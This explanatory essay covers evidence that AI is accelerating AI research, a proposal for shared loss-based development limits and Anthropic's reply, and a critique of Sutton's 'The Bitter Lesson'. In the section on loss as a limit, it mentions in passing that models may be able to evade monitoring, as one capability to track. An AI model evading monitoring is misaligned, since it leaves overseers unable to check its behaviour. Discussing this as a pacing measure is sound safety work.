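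A third possibility is that AI systems are speeding up the research itself. The main evidence concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI. METR found that capabilities at Anthropic had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before, and it guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra calculated that if compute grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double, because progress depends on compute as well as methods. Methods depend on experiments and researchers' labour. If the two matter equally, progress in methods scales with the square root of labour, so labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra then raised this to about ten, since easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally estimated their speed-up at about 12-fold.

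*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) builds a forecast on METR's figures. The same group wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. The most bullish of them had previously given a 50% chance that AI would replace the best human researchers before 2029. All of them now expect this to happen in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down.

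These conclusions rest on evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a blogger's thread that began in 2024, interprets the public scores differently. OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did. This is a good objection to the claim about Anthropic's capabilities, but it can't explain OpenAI's record, because reasoning training uses reinforcement learning, which comes after the stage of training that the loss measures.

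The acceleration could also be an artefact of measurement. Toby Ord, whose analysis of reinforcement learning is discussed earlier, raised this possibility for OpenAI's chart. The test consists of code, and developers have put more code into training data in recent years, which would make newer models look better than they are at predicting text in general. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that OpenAI did not correct for GPT-4o splitting text differently from GPT-4, but that change happened in 2024, so it can't have caused a break in 2026.

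Vladimir Ivanov, a researcher at the group Aether, tested part of Ord's objection on models whose parameters anyone can download. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) reports that the relation between loss and ability barely changed when he measured loss on web pages or a mixed collection instead of code. This makes the artefact less likely, though OpenAI may have changed its training mix more than the developers of these models did.

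### What would tell the explanations apart

Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. If the 2026 models lie on the same curve as the earlier ones, more compute explains the drop. If they lie below it, methods or data improved. OpenAI could test for an artefact by measuring all 13 models on several kinds of new text.

None of this would distinguish better methods invented by people from those invented with AI, since the loss is the same either way. Distinguishing them would require records of who did the research. With *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic started publishing how much of its AI research AI performs and how the company allocates compute. If other companies did the same, outsiders could check whether loss falls faster where AI does more of the work.

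The explanations also imply different outcomes for 2027. If OpenAI was catching up, the yearly fall should shrink back towards 0.07 or less as the backlog runs out. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the fall should stay large or grow. Pachocki expects the second outcome. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that he thinks a burst of advances in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them.

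### Loss as a shared limit

Pachocki published the record to support his proposal that AI developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a certain milestone. Loss has advantages for this purpose because it keeps falling smoothly after models have saturated a benchmark, and because it reflects better methods, which a limit on compute alone would miss, as well as more compute.

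Anthropic replied on December 4, 2026 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published the company's own loss curve. That curve also falls over time. Jared Kaplan led OpenAI's scaling-law work of 2020 and later co-founded Anthropic. He called loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

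The first drawback is that loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared it with AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. These are figures from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of his reply:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

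GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but are 22 points apart in ability. GPT-4.5 gained only 10 points over GPT-4o, despite a much larger pretraining run. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140. A limit on loss would have implied no progress from GPT-4o to o3 or across the three Claude models.

A company could also change its loss through the way it organises training or formats the test. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could be as capable as any other model. Kaplan's last concern is that a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous than pretraining. Companies might also spend the pause finding better ways to pretrain, then advance quickly once the limit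 rose.

The two companies' numbers can't be compared directly either, only their slopes, because each company uses its own code as the test. Two companies at the same limit might therefore have models of quite different strength, and nobody outside can check the measurements. Kaplan proposes tracking several things together, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. He also wants to share data with OpenAI and others and to support outside evaluators. The Rupture Brief points out that two recent OpenAI essays, one by Pachocki and one by Brockman and Sam Altman, don't mention outside evaluators.

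Ivanov estimated how much progress would slow if loss stopped falling. He used 19 open reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index as a linear function of its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. That is 52% (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved overall.

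If this carries over to the leading companies, a limit on loss would at most roughly halve the speed of progress, and Ivanov notes that halving might still be worthwhile. He is unsure whether it does. The open models improved while their developers were free to invest in both stages of training. Companies under a limit would put more into reinforcement learning, which could push the figure above 52%. Ord's finding that reinforcement learning needs far more compute than longer reasoning for the same gain suggests that this extra investment would bring smaller and smaller gains.

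## The bitter lesson: the argument and its objections

Scaling laws predict how one kind of model improves with more compute. Ten months before OpenAI published its first scaling laws, Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, made a broader claim. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation had beaten methods that rely on researchers' own knowledge. Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, describes the essay as almost a biblical text among people who build the leading language models. They ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from extra compute.

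### The argument

The essay is very short, and its argument has four steps:

1. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, researchers have far more of it.
2. Two kinds of method can use almost any amount of computation: search, which means trying out many possibilities, and learning. They produced the breakthroughs in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision.
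3. Building in human knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the built-in knowledge can even obstruct it.
4. Researchers should therefore build in only general procedures for discovering things, and leave the program to find out about objects, space or symmetry by itself.

Sutton concedes that the two approaches need not conflict. But he writes that in practice, time spent on one is time not spent on the other, people become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge complicates a method in ways that make it harder to scale.

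### The price of compute

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*. Among other objections, he argued that Moore's law was slowing and that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty.

That has not happened to AI chips, whose computing power per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023. But on a logarithmic scale, roughly three quarters of the growth in the leading training runs came from higher spending. Sutton wrote that more computation "inevitably becomes available", which describes falling prices better than investors' decisions. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, growth will probably slow because further large increases cost hundreds of billions of dollars with uncertain returns, and larger projects take longer to complete.

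### Chess and Go

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using both search and human knowledge. Its special chips let it examine about 200 million positions a second. To judge the positions where its search stopped, it used about 8,000 features that its engineers had designed with advice from grandmasters. The match is therefore mixed evidence for Sutton, who presents it as a defeat for researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.

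Go supports the essay's argument better. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to imitate moves from human games. Its input also included hand-designed features, such as the number of empty points next to each group of stones. AlphaGo Zero, published in 2017, used neither and learned only by playing against itself. It beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0. Its network design was also better, so the score does not isolate the effect of removing human knowledge. For a cleaner comparison, DeepMind trained a network of the same design on human games alone. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught one overtook it within a day.

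In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, Sutton described AlphaGo as largely a scaled-up TD-Gammon with a new kind of search added. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, learned from its own games, but its stronger versions also used hand-designed backgammon features.

Chess has since moved closer to Sutton's account but does not quite match it. AlphaZero, which applied AlphaGo Zero's approach to several games, beat Stockfish, a leading chess program with a hand-written evaluation formula. Stockfish's developers added a small neural network in 2020 and later deleted the formula. They kept a fast search with many rules that people invented and computers tested over huge numbers of games. This hybrid has usually beaten Leela Chess Zero, an open program that follows AlphaZero's design.

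### Speech and vision

In 1976, a program called Harpy met the target of a speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA. It searched a large network that its makers had built from knowledge of vocabulary, pronunciation and grammar. Sutton says that statistical methods won the contest, but they took over in the years after it. Neural networks later replaced them, so the long-run trend is as Sutton describes it.

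Vision is Sutton's strongest case, since AlexNet's error rate in 2012 was almost ten percentage points lower than that of the best system using hand-engineered features. SIFT features no longer have a role in recognition, but they are still used to match points between photographs.

"The Bitter Lesson" mentions training data only in passing, which is a gap in its argument. AlexNet needed ImageNet as well as GPUs, and the learned features of Collobert and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of words of unlabelled text. Hand-engineered features lasted longest on tabular data, where a hospital with 2,000 patient records, for example, cannot get more records by adding compute.

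### Whether built-in knowledge obstructs progress

The crossing learning curves support the first part of Sutton's third step, that built-in knowledge helps early and then levels off. There is less evidence that it obstructs progress. Koehn and colleagues found one clear example when restricting a translation system to grammatical phrases made its translations worse.

Sutton's explanation for whole fields is mostly about people. He told Patel that researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach, though he said he was speculating about why. Olazaran's history of the perceptron suggests that symbolic AI's greater access to money and computers was another cause. If so, knowledge-based methods held back their rivals by attracting the funding, and a different funder could have prevented this.

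### What people still design

Brooks's main objection is that human work has moved rather than disappeared. Convolution, for example, is a human design, and he thought that making networks learn what convolution builds in would increase the computation needed "by many orders of magnitude". People also choose each network's architecture and training procedure.

Brooks's other example is colour. One network for self-driving cars read a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this mistake because they know that stop signs are red, and they recognise red in any light. A camera's pixel values change with the light, and tens of millions of images had not taught the network to correct for that. Brooks would build the correction in. He argued that collecting and labelling enough images to teach it puts knowledge into the system just as much.

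Brooks was wrong about the effect of dropping convolution. The vision transformer omits most of it, yet when trained on enough images it beat the best convolutional network with less training compute. Convolution was a useful shortcut that stopped helping beyond a certain scale, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

Language models have a designed shortcut that has lasted longer, the *tokeniser*, a program that cuts text into tokens by a method people chose. An English token averages about four characters, so a model that read single characters would handle sequences about four times as long, and attention would compare about 16 times as many pairs. Most large models still use a tokeniser, even though compute has grown enormously.

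In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that researchers do need "fancy algorithms", provided the algorithms scale with computation. His position separates knowledge about a subject, such as grammar, from knowledge about how to learn. Attention mostly reflects knowledge about how to learn, since the same formula works on words, image patches and rows of a table. The distinction answers much of Brooks's case, but it makes the bitter lesson harder to refute, because anyone can call a design general once it has worked at scale.

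### Human knowledge in the training data

Sutton's essay warns researchers against building their own knowledge into their systems. In *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, a post for the ICLR conference's blog track, Anna Rogers points out that the essay does not mention the knowledge in text written by other people, which language models depend on completely.

Rogers thinks the comparison with chess and Go misled readers. A Go program can generate as many games as needed, choose which positions to study, and always determine who won. Text, however, has to be written by people, its quality varies with their motives, and developers must use what exists. She also compares choosing training text to raise scores on particular benchmarks with the old practice of writing hundreds of rules by hand, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern.

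The experiments of Patel and Han, in which better data saved about three times as much compute as better models, suggest that choosing data well matters a great deal. But choosing data differs from writing features because one program can score billions of pages, so the effort does not grow with the number of facts the model learns. Patel and Han also report Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could improve a dataset by training on different mixtures and comparing the results. If so, compute would gradually replace human judgement here as well, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

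### The hardware lottery

Sara Hooker, then at Google, offered a different explanation of why some methods won. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she uses the title phrase for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Sara Hooker's "The Hardware Lottery" uses neural networks as its main example of an idea that lost out because of the available hardware and later succeeded. Most of the necessary algorithms existed by the end of the 1980s. But ordinary processors handled instructions largely one at a time and fetched data through a single channel to memory, which made them poorly suited to the large matrix multiplications in neural networks. Special chips for neural networks appeared in the 1980s and 1990s but had too few buyers to survive. Symbolic AI, meanwhile, had LISP and Prolog, two programming languages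 well suited to logic. GPUs later gave neural networks suitable hardware. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

If hardware determines which ideas succeed, the history of AI is a biased sample of ideas, and "general methods" may have succeeded partly because they suited the chips. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image model meant to cope better with rotated objects, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips optimised for matrix multiplication. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry about transformers, which might crowd out models that generate text by other means. Chess had the opposite bias, because companies paid for special hardware to gain the prestige of beating a human champion.

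One reply is that researchers can influence hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for chips that are not yet common, which also creates a market for those chips. This is easier for rich companies because a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, by Hooker's estimate.

The history of neural networks also supports Sutton more than Hooker's term "hardware lottery" suggests. They spent decades on unsuitable hardware and still succeeded, on chips designed for other purposes. Hardware also doesn't fully explain the transformer's lead over recurrent networks. That lead grows with scale even when researchers count arithmetic operations, regardless of how fast a chip performs them. Hooker admits that it is difficult to test how well ideas that nobody has tried on suitable hardware would have worked, so the hardware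 lottery is a good reason for caution but weak evidence that some other approach would have done better.

### Each gain costs more

According to the compute law of Kaplan and colleagues, halving a model's loss takes about a million times more compute. Ord notes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. He argues that people in most fields would take such a ratio as a sign that an approach was scaling badly.

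This objection does not refute Sutton's claim, which is about which approach improves most, since alternatives such as n-gram models also scaled poorly. The objection matters more for the pace of future progress. If spending stopped growing while chip prices kept falling, the yearly fall in loss under the same law would shrink from about 8% to about 2%.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Hooker adds that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. Hooker's example is Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beats BLOOM with 176 billion and Falcon with 180 billion. But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens and BLOOM on about 0.37 trillion, so by the 6ND rule Llama 3 used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM. Falcon supports Hooker's point better, because it used about five times as much compute as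 Llama 3 and still performed worse.

### Sutton's doubts about language models

Sutton does not share many developers' view that large language models are the best proof of the bitter lesson. In the 2025 interview he said that they clearly use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". He expects that they will run out of text and that systems that learn from their own experience will overtake them. By 2026 he called them both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. In a lecture at MIT that May, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he said that people would have to wait and see whether another approach supersedes them.

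Sutton told Sequoia Capital that relying on synthetic data is "a big mistake", because any program that generates data describes a far simpler world than the real one. His interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, answered that engineers had to correct those simulators whenever they differed from reality.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel defends pretraining on human text. He accepts Sutskever's comparison of human text to fossil fuel, but argues that fossil fuel was a necessary step towards later sources of energy. He also argues that reinforcement learning could not have produced a model that wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from random starting weights, because a model needs to get some answers right before it can learn from success. AlphaGo was already superhuman even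 though it was first trained on human games. Trask argues in *The Bitter Lesson's Bitter Lesson* that learning everything from scratch discards the computation that evolution and culture have already done. Karpathy likewise thinks that animals get much of their ability from evolution, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*.

Sutton accepts that one could start from human knowledge and then switch to methods that scale, but says this turned out badly in every past case. That claim is too strong. AlphaGo started from human games and the reasoning models of the past two years started from human text, and both then improved greatly through reinforcement learning.

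In June 2026 Sutton argued that generative AI cannot evaluate its own outputs and therefore cannot make real discoveries, as reported in The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. This is wrong as a general claim, because OpenAI's models have since resolved open mathematical problems. In 2025 Sutton had treated mathematics as a special case because its rules are known in advance, whereas a program has to learn how the physical world responds by observing it.

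Sutton's alternative is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An OaK agent would set itself smaller problems, learn ways of solving them, and use what it learns to predict the results of its actions, all while in use. He acknowledged at MIT that he could not show a large-scale example, mainly because networks that keep learning still tend to forget what they knew or lose the ability to learn. He and Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to work on this. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* gives the company's long-term goal as an agent with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts. Brooks cited the same figure, the power consumption of a human brain, in arguing against Sutton in 2019. Hooker has also moved from criticism to business, and Kahn (2026), in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*, describes her company as a bet on AI that needs less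 computing power.

### The history and the advice

The essay makes a claim about the past and gives advice about the future, but nearly all the evidence concerns the past. The claim holds up well for Go, vision and language if it covers data as well as compute, and less neatly for chess. Sutton told Patel that the lesson is an observation about one 70-year period and need not apply to the next 70 years.

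The advice also depends on how long a researcher can wait. Suppose a general method needs 1,000 times more compute than a team has today before it beats a method with built-in knowledge:

| Growth in the team's compute | Increase after five years | Years until the general method wins |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law | 6× | 20 |
| 49% a year, a constant budget for AI chips | 7× | 17 |
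| Fivefold a year, as in the leading training runs | 3,125× | 4 |

For a company whose compute grows fivefold a year, Sutton's advice is sound even for a fairly short project. A university group on a constant budget would wait 17 years, and could reasonably use the method with built-in knowledge in the meantime. It could also use a general model that a richer company has already trained, an option that hardly existed when Sutton wrote the essay. Brooks's suggestion to compare the total cost of each solution, including people's time, is more useful to such a group than a rule that always favours the same kind of method.
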